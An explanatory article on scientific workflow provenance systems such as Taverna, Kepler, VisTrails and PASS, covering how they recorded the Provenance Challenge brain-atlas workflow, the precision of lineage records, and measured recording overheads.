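# Scientific workflow provenance systems and why recorded lineage was rarely used

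## What workflow provenance is and who set out to record it

Workflow provenance is the history of which programs ran, in what order and on which data, to produce the results of a scientific computation. Scientists seldom analyse data with a single program. They pass it through a series of programs, where one might align images, another average them and another draw the figure. A scientific workflow is such a computation represented as a graph, with a node for each step and a link wherever data passes between steps. Between about 2005 and 2015, research groups, many of them in Britain and the United States, built software that ran these workflows and automatically recorded what each step read and wrote. Taverna, Kepler and VisTrails were among the best known. The records helped people rerun and debug computations, but scientists seldom consulted them when analysing or publishing results.

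### Descriptions, records and graphs

In the art world, provenance is the documented history of a work or its chain of ownership, which helps establish whether the work is authentic and so what it is worth. In *The First Provenance Challenge*, Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues applied the idea to data, arguing that people could better judge a data item's quality if they knew its origin. The provenance of a data item, also called its lineage, is the history of its production, back to the original inputs.

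Researchers never fully agreed on the vocabulary. An incubator group at the W3C, the consortium that sets technical standards for the web, thought the word "provenance" was too broad to have a universal definition, and Moreau and colleagues complained that their field lacked consistent terminology. Even a step in a workflow was called a "processor" in Taverna, an "actor" in Kepler, and a "module" in VisTrails.

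Researchers agreed early on a distinction between the workflow description and the run record. The description, or prospective provenance, is the plan, with its steps, links and settings, and it exists before anything runs. The run record, or retrospective provenance, is the stored account of one execution. *The ALPS project release 2.0* (2011), which presents a software package for simulating strongly correlated quantum systems, describes retrospective provenance as a detailed log that also covers the computing environment. A laboratory that runs one workflow a hundred times has one description and a hundred run records. A reader can learn from the description that alignment comes before averaging, but needs the run record to find out which scan was used in a particular run or what day the alignment ran.

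A lineage graph represents the record of a run as a network, with a node for every data item and every step that ran. Each step links back to the items it used, and each item produced by a step links back to that step. An item's lineage consists of all the steps and items reached by following these links from its node, back to and including the original inputs. An original input has an empty lineage. Because a step can only use data that already exists, the graph has no loops and the search always ends.

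### The brain-atlas workflow

Much of what is known about these systems comes from the Provenance Challenge, a series of exercises between 2006 and 2011 in which research teams recorded the same workflow and then answered the same questions about it. The first two exercises used a workflow that makes a "brain atlas", an average picture of several brains. Its ten input files hold four new brain scans and one reference scan, each stored as a three-dimensional image and a header file that describes it.

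The program align_warp compares a new scan with the reference scan and works out how to shift and reshape the new one until the two match. Its output is a set of warp parameters, that is, instructions for the reshaping. The program reslice carries those instructions out. Once all four scans have been through both programs, softmean averages them into one atlas image, slicer cuts that image through its centre along each of the three axes, and convert turns each cut into an ordinary picture file. That makes 15 steps:

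| Program | Steps in the workflow | Files each step reads | Files each step writes | Steps behind the Atlas X Graphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| align_warp | 4 | a new scan and the reference scan (4 files) | 1 set of warp parameters | 4 |
| reslice | 4 | 1 set of warp parameters | 1 resliced image, 1 header | 4 |
| softmean | 1 | 4 resliced images, 4 headers | 1 atlas image, 1 header | 1 |
| slicer | 3 | the atlas image and its header | 1 slice | 1 |
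| convert | 3 | 1 slice | 1 graphic | 1 |
| Total | 15 | | | 11 |

The Atlas X Graphic is the picture cut along the x axis. A convert step made it from one slice, which a slicer step had made from the atlas image and its header. Softmean made those two files from eight resliced files. Four reslice steps made the resliced files using four sets of warp parameters, which four align_warp steps had made from the ten original files. The lineage therefore holds 11 of the 15 steps and 25 earlier data items (1 + 2 + 8 + 4 + 10). It leaves out the two slicer steps and two convert steps that made the y and z pictures, along with their four output files, because nothing from them went into the x picture. With the picture itself included, the full graph has 37 nodes and 47 links, even though the organisers had deliberately chosen a simple example.

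The count excludes the programs' settings. Anyone repeating the work would need to know that each align_warp step ran with the option "-m 12", which selects a warping model with 1,365 parameters.

Another oddity is that the organisers list only the warp parameters as inputs to reslice, although reslice transforms the original scan and so must get it by some unlisted route. The total stays the same here because every scan is already in the lineage through align_warp. In a workflow without that second path, an unlisted input would be missing from the lineage.

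To make taking part easier, the organisers supplied all the intermediate files and let teams replace the real programs with "dummy" steps that accepted the right inputs and returned the right outputs. A file-level lineage graph is the same either way. It shows eight files going into softmean and two coming out, but not how the averaging works or whether any took place.

The first of the Challenge's questions asked for "everything that caused Atlas X Graphic to be as it is". Following the links backwards instead gives everything that could have influenced it. Joe Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, explained the difference to provenance researchers at a workshop in February 2009, according to ;login:, the magazine of the computing association USENIX. Suppose that one dose of a medicine cures a patient and two doses would be fatal. Doctor A gives a dose on Monday. Doctor B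 gives none on Tuesday because the patient has already had one, and on Wednesday the patient is alive. A's dose caused B to withhold a second, which caused the patient to be alive. But A's dose did not cause the patient to be alive on Wednesday, since without it the patient would have been alive then whatever B did. Lineage includes every earlier link in a chain, even one that did not cause the result. The header of the reference scan is in the lineage of the x picture, but one cannot tell from the graph alone whether a different header would have changed a single pixel.

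### What the builders wanted it for

Many of the people who set out to record provenance mainly wanted to make results reproducible. Moreau and colleagues reported that some scientists who used large shared computing systems thought workflow software would have to track provenance routinely for others to repeat the work. For the brain atlas, that means keeping the ten input files, the order of the steps and settings such as "-m 12".

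Trust was a closely related aim. The call for papers for the 2006 International Provenance and Annotation Workshop (IPAW) described scientific data passing through many databases and services that copy, correct and transform it. The organisers wrote that a user's trust in the data depends greatly on where it came from, "yet this information is seldom captured". Moreau's 2009 survey, *The Foundations for Provenance on the Web*, listed verifying data products and inferring their quality among the uses of provenance. It also listed attribution and credit in curated databases, which experts compile and maintain by hand. The brain atlas also owes credit to Denise Head and colleagues. Its scans came from a public archive, which held them because the group had published a study of normal ageing and Alzheimer's disease.

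Following the same graph in the opposite direction shows which files an error affects. If the third new scan turned out to be corrupt, the links forward from it would lead to one set of warp parameters, two resliced files, the atlas image and its header, three slices and all three final graphics. That is 11 of the 20 files the workflow produces. The other nine, which come from aligning and reslicing the remaining scans, are unaffected. Chapman and Rosenthal, in *Provenance Needs Incentives for Everyone*, call this "taint analysis" and point out that it loses much of its value when one group along the way has recorded nothing and the path breaks.

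These aims require rather different information. Tracing a corrupt scan takes little more than a complete graph. Judging whether the atlas is any good also requires knowing what a 1,365-parameter warp does to the scan of an ageing brain, which the run record does not include unless a person adds it.

### How the movement began

In Britain the money came through the e-Science programme, a public effort to give researchers shared computing and data over networks. Its myGrid project began in 2001 under Carole Goble at the University of Manchester, with £3.5 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Four other English universities, the European Bioinformatics Institute and companies including GlaxoSmithKline and IBM took part. Bioinformatics suited the programme because analyses had to combine databases and tools scattered across many institutions. By October 2003,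 according to the bibliography *Provenance Publications*, project members had published a paper on annotating, linking and browsing provenance logs.

The myGrid team built Taverna, mainly for biologists who wanted to combine databases and analysis services on the web. Kepler came from a collaboration centred on several University of California campuses, and its early users included ecologists. They assembled a workflow by dragging components into a diagram, according to *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020). A group at the University of Utah designed VisTrails to manage visualisations and later widened it into a general workflow system. Its users included the physicists of the ALPS project, and *Enabling Reproducible Science with VisTrails* (2013) cites applications in ecological modelling, climate research and the teaching of visualisation.

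Other American groups worked on provenance at the same time. Ian Foster and Michael Wilde, at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory, tracked it in what they called a virtual data grid. At Harvard, Margo Seltzer's group built provenance recording into the storage system, underneath whatever programs a scientist ran. Database researchers had a different starting point. In *Data Provenance*, Buneman and Tan trace their interest to curated databases, where people copy and edit entries by hand and later need to know where an entry came from.

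These communities had already met in Chicago in October 2002 and in Edinburgh in December 2003. About 50 people came to the third meeting, the IPAW workshop in Chicago on 3–5 May 2006. During a session on standards, the participants began to agree that they did not understand one another's systems well enough to standardise anything. That month, Moreau and Simon Miles, both at the University of Southampton, drafted a common exercise with Wilde and Foster. This was the first Provenance Challenge, which they meant to be "informative rather than competitive". They published it on 19 June. Sixteen teams responded, and the exercise closed with a two-day workshop in Washington in September.

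### The forecast of 2009

Confidence in provenance was high by the end of the decade. At the February 2009 workshop where Halpern spoke, Seltzer gave a talk as if from 2019 and told the audience that provenance had won. In the imagined future that ;login: summarised, storage systems, programming languages and web browsers all collected provenance, and nobody could switch the collection off. Investigators could trace any virus to the website it came from, and email provenance had ended spam.

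Seltzer also explained how the victory had come about. Storage had become almost free, and processors had so many cores that a hundred could do nothing but record provenance without anyone noticing. Standards had grown out of practice rather than starting with a committee. Demand had come from a 2010 statute, passed after the financial crisis, that required companies to prove they complied with new regulations. Provenance was a convenient way to do so. When someone in the audience asked about people who did not care about any of this, Seltzer replied that they would not be affected, because the recording was invisible and cost them essentially nothing. The audience had doubts, particularly about surveillance, and one member joked about a "provenance-free Finland".

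In October 2009, Cheney, Chong, Seltzer and two colleagues published the conference paper *Provenance: A Future History*. They expected provenance to play "a central role in emerging advanced digital infrastructures". Chapman and Rosenthal describe the forecast as a dream of pervasive provenance within the next ten years. It extended beyond "critical applications such as banking or medical records" to social networking sites. Cheney and colleagues also described hard open problems in security and in the formal meaning of provenance. Chapman and Rosenthal credit them with naming further obstacles, including incomplete records and incompatible systems.

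Seltzer's account is almost entirely about the supply of provenance, with recording becoming cheap, then universal, then compulsory. The people who benefit are mostly those with a reason to check up on others, such as auditors and virus hunters. The magazine's summary does not mention scientists looking up the history of a result. In 2011, two years into the ten, Chapman and Rosenthal called progress slow. They agreed that the technical obstacles were real, but said that at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for government, everyone they approached thought provenance "would be cool" and nobody would spend resources on it. As far as they could tell, only a small fraction of scientists used general-purpose provenance tools.

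## How Taverna, Kepler and VisTrails recorded a run

Taverna, Kepler and VisTrails could record a run without help from the scientist because each had a workflow engine, the program that starts every step and supplies its data. All data passed between steps goes through the engine, which can record it, but the engine cannot record what a step does with the data it receives. Developers had to decide which events should trigger a record, how to identify each data item, and whether to store the item itself or only a pointer to it. Their choices differed, so the brain-atlas workflow produced quite different records in the three systems.

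### Taverna: values at the ports of a step

A Taverna step has named inputs and outputs, known as ports, and the engine makes its record from the values that arrive at and leave them. Missier, Belhajjame and colleagues (2008), in *Data Lineage Model for Taverna Workflows with Lightweight Annotation Requirements*, define three main kinds of entry:

- xform([X1/x1, …, Xn/xn], Y/y, P/p) means that execution p of step P produced the value y at output Y from the values x1 to xn at its inputs. A step with two outputs gets two such entries.
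- xfer(X/x, Y/x) means that the value x went along a link from output X of one step to input Y of another.
- member(xi, x, i) means that xi is the item at position i in the list x.

To find the lineage of a value, a program follows the xform entries backwards from it.

The entries refer to values by identifier. The University of Manchester's *Provenance Challenge* page describes a 2009 version of Taverna in which every value passed between steps has a URI, a unique name written like a web address. According to Apache Taverna's *Provenance management*, an internal database holds the records, and the Taverna workbench uses it to display previous runs and their intermediate results. For a large file, the value passed between steps is usually a string giving the file's location. The URI then identifies only the string, and somebody may since have moved or overwritten the file.

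Taverna also records failures. When a step fails, Taverna creates an error value with its own kind of identifier and a description of what went wrong, and passes it along the links like any other data. Later steps that receive the error return it without running, and a user can trace it back to the step that failed.

The most useful feature of Taverna's records was that they traced each item in a list separately. For the convenience of workflow designers, Taverna lets a step that expects a single string receive a list of strings. It runs the step once for each item and collects the outputs into a list in the same order. Each execution gets its own xform entry, with member entries that give the positions of its input and output. In the third Provenance Challenge, which used an astronomy workflow, a step that loads one file into a database table received a list of three file names. The Manchester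 team's record shows three executions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, which used the values test12, test14 and test16 respectively. A user can therefore trace the third table to the third file alone.

The brain atlas fits this scheme well. *Provenance Challenge 1 workflow* (2010), a mock-up on the workflow-sharing site myExperiment, has five steps, one for each program, instead of 15. Taverna repeats four of them automatically, once for each scan or axis. Softmean runs once because its designer declared that it takes the whole list of resliced images. The run record still contains all 15 executions.

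### Kepler: a listener and a log of tokens

In Kepler, data travel along the links in packets called tokens, and each execution of a step is called a firing. Several groups wrote recorders for Kepler, and at least three tried theirs on the brain atlas.

*IPAW Provenance Challenge* describes the recorder that Schuchardt, Stephan and colleagues built at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The recorder is a passive listener that stores a description of each event the engine emits, without affecting the run. The events are the start and stop of an execution, an error, the firing of a step and the sending of a token. A step can also report information that only it has access to, though the team did not use this for the brain atlas. The descriptions are stored as triples, which are statements of the form "this file, is an input of, that step".

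Every step, data item and setting gets a newly generated web address as its identifier. The softmean step was "softmean391011653" in one run and "softmean-441843452" in another, so the two executions stay distinct although the program is the same. The recorder can represent an item's content in three ways. It can store the value itself, which suits a setting such as "-m 12". It can store a hash, a short code computed from the content, which can be used later to check whether two items are identical but not to recover either. Or it can store a reference and put a copy of the file in the provenance store, which is how the team handled image files. Copying protects the record from later changes to the original but uses more storage. Several steps read the reference scan, so the store ended up with duplicates of it.

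A listener receives only the token, so when a token held text, Schuchardt and colleagues could tell whether it was a file name only by checking whether a file of that name existed. They also could not control the order in which steps fired, so the fourth align_warp step sometimes produced the file warp1.warp. Anyone relying on file names would have attributed that file to the wrong scan.

The team's Provenance Challenge record of the softmean step, from a run on 17 May 2007, has these entries:

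| Name in the record | Type | Relation to the step | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmean | process | the step itself, part of the workflow "stage2" | time 17:32:38 |
| resliced1.img | data | input | the file |
| resliced2.img | data | input | the file |
| resliced3.img | data | input | the file |
| resliced4.img | data | input | the file |
| Overwrite | parameter | setting | y |
| ScalingSuffix | parameter | setting | null |
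| atlas.img | data | output | the file |
| atlas.hdr | data | output | the file |

The four resliced headers are missing, although a record that a University of Chicago team made with other software for the first Provenance Challenge lists all eight inputs. The Provenance Challenge's *ES3* page, from a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, shows that the command that starts softmean contains only the output header, the settings "y" and "null", and the four image files. Softmean locates the other headers by filename, because each has the same name as its image. An engine can record only the links that somebody drew, so a Kepler designer who drew only the links that the command requires got a record with four inputs, and one who followed the organisers' list got eight.

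In *A Model for User-Oriented Data Provenance in Pipelined Scientific Workflows*, Bowers, McPhillips and colleagues proposed a sparser log for Kepler. It has one row for each time a step reads a token, writes a token or resets its state. Each row gives the port or step, the type of event, the token's identifier and a count of the firings so far. In the group's Provenance Challenge entry, the convert step that produced the Atlas X Graphic takes three rows: a reset, a read of the token that slicer had written, and a write of a new token. Softmean, which in this version does read all eight files, takes 11 rows, for one reset, eight reads and two writes. A second table links each token to a data object, and a third links the object to its value, here the path of a file. When a step passes an object on unchanged, the object keeps its identifier but the token gets a new one, so the log still shows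 which steps the object went through.

The log records resets because some steps keep state from one firing to the next. For example, a step might receive 24 temperature readings a day and, after each one, write the average for the day so far. The 24th average depends on all 24 readings. The step clears its state at midnight, so the 25th average depends only on the 25th reading. A log of only reads and writes would not show this. Assuming that each output depends on whatever the step had read since its previous output would link the 24th average to only one reading. Assuming that it depends on everything the step had ever read would link the 25th average to all 25. With resets in the log, Bowers and colleagues can state an exact rule. When a step resets at firing counts b and e, with no reset in between, a token it wrote at count c1 depends on a token it read at count c2 if b ≤ c2 ≤ c1 <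 e.

Kepler logs reads and writes automatically, but it cannot detect when a step begins an independent task. The step's programmer has to add code that signals the reset. If the programmer forgets, the log has no visible gap, but the dependencies it records are wrong.

Kepler's archived design notes discuss what a recorder might have to keep. Recording a file's name is not enough, because people rename files. The recorder should keep an unchangeable copy of the workflow description as it was at run time, not just its name, because the owner may edit the description between runs. A search of GenBank, the public database of genetic sequences, may return different results on different days, which is a reason to store the results along with the query. The notes acknowledge that storing every intermediate item is not always practical, which leaves the developer to guess which items someone will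 want later.

### VisTrails: the user's edits and a log beside them

VisTrails began by recording the history of edits to a workflow. Scientists who explore data visually tend to change their workflows constantly, adding a step or adjusting a colour scale, and later want to return to a version that worked. As Scheidegger, Koop and colleagues (2007) explain in *Tackling the Provenance Challenge One Layer at a Time*, whenever the user adds or deletes a step or changes a setting, VisTrails stores that action as a link from the old version of the workflow to the new one. If the user goes back to an earlier version and tries something else, a new branch starts there. The versions form a tree, and the program can rebuild any of them by replaying the edits from the root. Storing only the edits takes much less space than storing every version in full.

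For the Challenge, the team built the brain-atlas workflow and then a variant in which two programs replaced convert. Both are nodes of one tree, and the actions on the path between them show how one became the other, which a log of executions does not. Taverna records very little of this. According to its documentation, it leaves the history of edits to the scientist, who can use file names or version-control software. It does give a workflow a new internal identifier at each change and keep a list of the old ones, so one can tell that two workflows have a common ancestor, but not what anyone changed.

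VisTrails added execution logging late, after it was already recording workflow edits. The team wrote in its entry for the first Challenge that the system had no mechanism for logging executions, because the project had concentrated on workflow design, and that it added one for the exercise. The log was stored in a database and recorded which steps ran, on which machine and for how long, with each entry pointing to a node of the version tree. Steps could also write annotations to the log while they ran. The team used this to save the contents of the scans' header files, which were not in the workflow description. For the second Challenge in 2007, the team's file of edits was 76.6 kilobytes and its execution log was 11.3 kilobytes.

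VisTrails therefore splits the record of softmean between the log and the workflow version. The log records that the step ran, when, and on which machine. It also points to the workflow version, which holds the step's settings and its links to reslice and slicer. Scheidegger and colleagues chose this division because a log that repeated a step's name and settings at every execution would store the same information many times. The VisTrails developers compared the formats in their 2007 Provenance Challenge entry. A reader can trace lineage from a Taverna log alone, but needs the workflow description as well to trace it from a VisTrails log.

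The early VisTrails log also did not include the intermediate data. To answer a Challenge question about the averaged images that softmean had produced, the system could only show the part of the workflow that would produce them again. The user could then add a step to save the images and run that part of the workflow. This worked as long as the inputs and programs had not changed, but the user could not tell from the new images whether a disk had corrupted the originals.

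### Black-box steps and coarse lineage

All three engines treat a step as a black box, recording its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. Missier and colleagues point out that database researchers had an easier task, because a query consists of a small set of well-defined operations and one can calculate which rows contributed to a result. A workflow may call any program, and in Taverna it often calls a web service on somebody else's computer. Unless a person supplies more information, the only safe assumption is that every output of a step depends on every input, so the recorded lineage is coarse.

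The loss can be large when the data are lists. Suppose a biologist has 100 genes and a service that returns a protein sequence for each. If the service accepts a whole list, Taverna calls it once and writes one xform entry linking the list of 100 genes to the list of 100 sequences. The entry doesn't show which gene produced which sequence, so it is consistent with 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of input and output, of which only 100 are real. If the service accepts one gene at a time, Taverna calls it 100 times and writes 100 entries, each linking one gene to its sequence, so the record contains exactly the 100 real pairs. The precision of the record therefore depends on how the service's developer declared its input, even if the sequences are identical in both cases.

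| How the service takes the 100 genes | Calls | Possible pairs in the record | Genes in the lineage of one sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one list | 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| One at a time | 100 | 100 | 1 |

A single coarse step can make the lineage imprecise even if every other step on the path is precise. If the 100 sequences go through a second step one at a time and then through a third as one list, each final output again has all 100 genes in its lineage. Designers also have a reason to send the whole list at once, because one call to a remote service is usually faster than 100.

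Coarse lineage is mostly right for softmean, because an average of four scans depends on all four. But eight input files and two output files make 16 possible input-output pairs, and not every pair is necessarily a real dependency. In the Taverna mock-up on myExperiment, softmean is a short script that joins the four headers into one header and the four images into one image, so only eight of the pairs are real. This is clear from the script, but Taverna does not analyze it and records only one list going in and one list coming out.

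One of the Kepler groups got finer lineage by having each step record which items it used to make each new item. In the version described on the Provenance Challenge's *Data and Knowledge Systems* page, the data travel in nested collections, and each step works on one collection at a time. The group tested this in a single run with three sets of scans, containing four, three and two scans. The run made three pictures for each set, nine in all. Connecting every picture with every scan would produce 81 pairs, but the record contains 27 (3 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 2) because it connects each picture only with the scans in its own set. However, someone has to write the steps in this special form, whereas Taverna can use existing services unchanged.

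### The annotations that Missier and colleagues proposed

Missier and colleagues looked for something in between. A designer could in principle describe the working of every step in full and turn the black boxes into white ones, but they thought that this would probably be too much to ask. With no description at all, the lineage is complete but cluttered and vague. They proposed a handful of optional annotations, each of which removes one kind of vagueness:

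| Annotation | Who supplies it | Effect on the lineage |
|---|---|---|
| This input is a setting, not data | designer | The setting appears as background information and no longer as a source of the output |
| This output depends only on these inputs | designer | Links to the other inputs disappear |
| Items in the input and output lists match one to one | designer | In the gene example, 10,000 possible pairs become 100 |
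| The step combines its inputs with a named function | designer | The links stay as they are, with the function's name beside them |
| The step sorted the list in this order | the step, while it runs | Each item leads back to its place in the unsorted list |

Taverna's iteration over a list has the same effect as the one-to-one annotation, but nobody has to write an annotation because the engine itself splits the list.

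Other annotations reduce clutter in the lineage. The paper's motivating example searches the medical literature for a term such as "Alzheimers disease", picks out the names of proteins in the abstracts, and looks up diseases associated with those proteins. A biologist would describe this as three operations, but the workflow also has many small adapters, or "shims", that only convert one service's output into the format the next one accepts, and every shim appears in the lineage. Under the proposal, a user who asks for the lineage of a result can name the steps of interest or exclude a path, and the answer leaves out the rest. Taverna already let users tag a step as "boring", which removed it from the diagram. The designer can also mark a step as stateless, meaning the same input always gives the same output. The system may then skip recording what a shim did if it takes little compute, and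 rerun it if someone asks for that part of the lineage.

The paper works through a pattern of seven steps. The designer marks two inputs as settings and one step as matching its lists one to one, and the user leaves out one path and one further step. These choices make the lineage tree of the final result much shorter and split it into three branches around the one-to-one step, one for each list item. The branches rejoin on either side of that step, where the record is still coarse. To follow single items from beginning to end, a designer has to annotate every list-handling step.

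Missier and colleagues demonstrated this on one example. They did not measure how many annotations a typical workflow would need or whether designers would write them, and they noted that descriptions of what services do were "a scarce commodity". A designer could also get an annotation wrong, and Taverna has no way to check it. Suppose the designer marks the gene service as one-to-one, and one day the service silently skips gene 37 because it has no sequence for it. The 37th sequence now belongs to gene 38, the 38th to gene 39, and so on. The record would look more precise than the coarse record, which was vague but correct, yet it would attribute 63 of the 99 sequences to the wrong gene.

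### Recorders that watch the operating system

Two teams in the Challenge recorded provenance at the operating system level instead of using a workflow engine. Every program opens, reads and writes files through the operating system, so a recorder there can observe any program, even one that was not written to record provenance.

Seltzer's group at Harvard took this approach furthest with PASS, short for provenance-aware storage system. Holland, Seltzer and colleagues (2007) explain in *PASSing the provenance challenge* that they modified the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, and left the scientific programs alone. To record the brain atlas, they ran the organisers' sample script. Events in the kernel, such as the start of a program or a write to a file, trigger the recording. PASS usually creates a new numbered version of a file when a program opens it, writes to it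 and closes it. The record of each version consists of name-value pairs, including the inputs, the command and the user's environment settings. PASS stores such records permanently only for files. It copies what it recorded about a running program into the record of each file the program wrote, so one execution of reslice appears twice, once with the image and once with the header.

ES3, the Santa Barbara system, monitors a script from outside as it runs, without modifying the kernel. It records files, the programs that transform them, the links between the two, and a "workflow" that covers everything from the start of the recorded process to its exit. A configuration file lists what to ignore, such as system libraries and temporary files. ES3 can identify a file by a checksum of its content. If one script writes a file and another reads it a month later, the matching checksums connect the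 two runs, even though no workflow engine linked them.

These recorders can capture what the engines miss. The AIR programs, the package that includes softmean, open or create files that are not mentioned in the workflow, and VisTrails could not detect those files. Its developers wrote that doing so would have required access to the operating system, which they said PASS and ES3 had. Holland and colleagues add that such a recorder covers everything a scientist does on the machine. A quick trial at the command line, which may turn out to be the important one, gets the same record as a planned run.

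The drawback is the volume of output. When Holland and colleagues asked PASS for the full history of the Atlas X Graphic, they got more than five megabytes of text about nearly 5,000 objects, even after the query tool had removed 66,026 duplicates and 2,308 versions that added no information. The file-level lineage graph of the same picture has 36 earlier nodes. The PASS output also included the history of how someone had compiled the AIR programs. Holland and colleagues defend part of this detail, since a changed system library can alter a result and a workflow engine would not detect the change. But they also call the output too large to be useful and a way of summarising it "urgently necessary".

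The operating system also does not represent scientific steps. PASS recorded a process named softmean, which could have been any version of that program or a different program with the same name. The Challenge divided the workflow into five stages, and one question covered stages 3 to 5. Neither PASS nor ES3 recorded stages, so both teams had to select the relevant part by other means. PASS and ES3 also record less detail than Taverna about the contents of a file. If a program reads a file of 100 genes and writes a file of 100 sequences, they record that one file led to the other, but not the individual genes. Holland and colleagues expected a complete solution to combine system monitoring with a workflow engine.

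## What recording cost in time, storage and labour

Recording a run makes it slower, takes up disk space, and requires people to prepare the workflow so that the recorder captures useful information. Researchers often measured the slowdown and sometimes the storage. They described the labour but seldom measured it.

### The same recorder at 3% and at 150%

The usual measure of slowdown is the overhead, which is the extra running time as a share of the time without recording:

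overhead = (time with recording − time without recording) / time without recording

A run that takes 100 minutes without recording and 110 minutes with it has an overhead of 10%.

The same recorder can have very different overheads on different workflows. *Provenance for MapReduce-based Data-Intensive Workflows* (Crawl, Wang and Altintas, 2011) reports tests of Kepler workflows on Hadoop, software that splits a job into many tasks and spreads them over a cluster. The Word Count workflow counted the words in up to 300 megabytes of text. Another workflow used the program BLAST to compare 20,000 genetic sequences with a 20-gigabyte reference database. On clusters of two to eight machines, Word Count took about 2.5 times as long with recording as without, while the BLAST workflow took 1.03 times as long.

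The number of events recorded per second of useful work explains more of the difference in overhead than Word Count's larger input, which is the reason Crawl and colleagues gave. On 300 megabytes of text, Word Count produced 16,317,464 links between data items and executions of steps in a run lasting minutes, while BLAST produced 4,493 in a run lasting hours. Word Count's input was larger only in the data that passed through Kepler, since BLAST also read the 20-gigabyte database, of which the recorder kept just the file path. Adding machines shortened both runs but did not reduce the overhead, presumably because each machine still had as much to record for every second of work.

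A rough calculation with the brain-atlas workflow shows the effect of step length. It needs a cost per step, and Simmhan, Plale and colleagues, in *Performance Evaluation of the Karma Provenance Framework for Scientific Workflows*, measured one for Karma, a recorder that Indiana University built for weather-forecasting workflows. Their test step took in ten data items, put out ten and did no other work. With more than 1.5 million entries already in the store, Karma needed an average of 74 milliseconds to record one execution. Suppose that each of the 15 brain-atlas steps costs the same, that the steps run one after another, and that each waits for the recorder. Recording then adds 15 × 0.074 = 1.11 seconds to the run, however long the steps are:

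| Average length of a step | Run without recording | Run with recording | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 1.26 seconds | 740% |
| 1 second | 15 seconds | 16.1 seconds | 7.4% |
| 10 seconds | 150 seconds | 151.1 seconds | 0.74% |
| 100 seconds | 1,500 seconds | 1,501.1 seconds | 0.07% |

The Challenge allowed teams to replace the imaging programs with dummy steps. A team that did so might be in the top row, and a team that ran the real programs might be in a lower one.

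Measurements of a later recorder, ProvLake, agree well with this arithmetic. *Efficient Runtime Capture of Multiworkflow Data Using Provenance* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on 36 artificial workloads, each repeated at least 50 times with and without recording. The average task length ranged from 0.1 to 100 seconds, the number of tasks from 30 to 3,000, and the number of recorded values per task from 20 to 200. The overhead was around 1% when tasks lasted 10 seconds and about 0.1% when they lasted 100 seconds. The number of values per task made little difference except in the shortest tasks.

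Recorders in the operating system follow the same pattern. On the first version of PASS, the Harvard system, a biologist's BLAST job took 315 seconds instead of 309, an overhead of about 2%. Compiling the Linux kernel, which involves many short processes, took 2,461 seconds instead of 2,227, or 10.5% longer. Creating 2,500 small files took 3.02 seconds instead of 0.91, an overhead of 232%, though the user waited only about two extra seconds.

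### Writing at once or later, nearby or far away

Recording an event also delays a workflow more if the step has to wait while the recorder stores it. In *PReServ*, Groth, Miles and Moreau compared synchronous and asynchronous recording on a workflow for studying how far protein sequences can be compressed. The workflow and the PReServ provenance store ran on separate computers on a local network. In synchronous recording, the workflow sent each record to the store as it ran, while in asynchronous recording it collected the records in a local file and sent them after the run. The asynchronous overhead stayed below 10%. The synchronous overhead was higher, and it rose further when the workflow also recorded details such as the scripts that each step had run.

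By their figures, processing one rearrangement of the sequences took about 4.5 seconds and produced six records. Storing a ready-made record took 18 milliseconds when the sender and the store were on the same machine, so storing six would take 108 milliseconds, or about 2.4% of the processing time. This estimate leaves out the time needed to compose the records and send them over the network, so a test on one machine can understate how much recording slows a real workflow.

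A shared store can also become a bottleneck. Simmhan and colleagues ran up to 36 ten-step workflows at once, recording them with Karma and with PReServ. With 36, each workflow took an average of 18 seconds to record with Karma and 56 with PReServ. But Karma received its records asynchronously through a message broker, while the PReServ client recorded synchronously, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stores' design. PReServ was faster than Karma at some lighter loads, with 12 to 20 simultaneous workflows.

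Later designers tried to stop recording from delaying the workflow. Crawl and colleagues wrote to the database asynchronously, in batches of up to 500 entries. ProvLake queues its records on the machine where the step runs, sends them in batches, and leaves most of the processing to a server. Souza and colleagues compared ProvLake with Komadu, a recorder that requires the workflow to build the provenance relationships itself. In the worst case, with hundreds of tasks lasting about 0.1 seconds each, the workflow ran 1.1 times slower with ProvLake and 369 times slower with Komadu. With thousands of tasks, Komadu timed out. With 100-second tasks, the two performed about equally well wherever both could run. ProvLake was the team's own system, though they did try to tune Komadu using the published guides.

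When writing is delayed, users can't query a record that is still in the queue, and a crash could destroy it. When Souza and colleagues set the queue length to one, records became available almost immediately, but the overhead rose. The overhead formula also leaves out the server, which Souza and colleagues recommend running on separate hardware, such as one node of a cluster. If a laboratory with 12 machines sets one aside for recording, it loses 8% of its computing capacity, even if the workflows on the other 11 run only 0.1% slower.

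### What the published overheads add up to

Carata, Akoush and colleagues, in *A Primer on Provenance*, collected the overheads that the developers of eight systems had reported:

| System | What it records | Reported time overhead |
|---|---|---|
| VisTrails | workflow steps | 1% |
| ZOOM | workflow steps | 1% |
| PASS, second version | operating-system events | 1–23% |
| SPADE | operating-system events | 10% |
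| SPROV | calls to the standard C library | 11% |
| Burrito | operating-system events and user notes | 12% |
| RAMP | single records in big-data jobs | 20–75% |
| Lipstick | operations inside big-data jobs | 3 times |

Carata and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because each team chose its own workloads. Still, the table fits the expectation that recording finer detail adds more overhead. The two workflow systems are at the bottom of the range, and the two systems that record lineage within big-data jobs are at the top. Stamatogiannakis, Kazmi and colleagues noted in *Trade-offs in Automatic Provenance Capture* that no systematic study had measured the trade-off between detail, ease of installation and speed.

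The overhead of recording provenance in a real workflow could be hard to measure. Simmhan and colleagues wanted to test Karma on a storm forecast, but the experiment would have occupied 320 computing nodes for a week. In a sample run, competition for disk access made the running times vary so much that they couldn't determine the effect of recording. They therefore used a simulated workflow that produced the same records but did no computation. This showed how long recording took, but gave no real running time to compare it with.

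Recent studies also report low overhead, though they do not always measure the same thing. Bountris, Thamsen and Leser (2025) describe *HyProv*, a system that keeps a small central graph of a workflow's tasks and leaves the bulky logs and performance data in their existing databases. They ran an artificial workflow of 1,000 tasks five times. HyProv's components used an average of 0.06 processor cores and 1.46 gibibytes of memory, each under 1% of what a single cluster node had (16 cores and 256 gigabytes). Half of the events reached the central graph within 23 milliseconds and 95% within 131.

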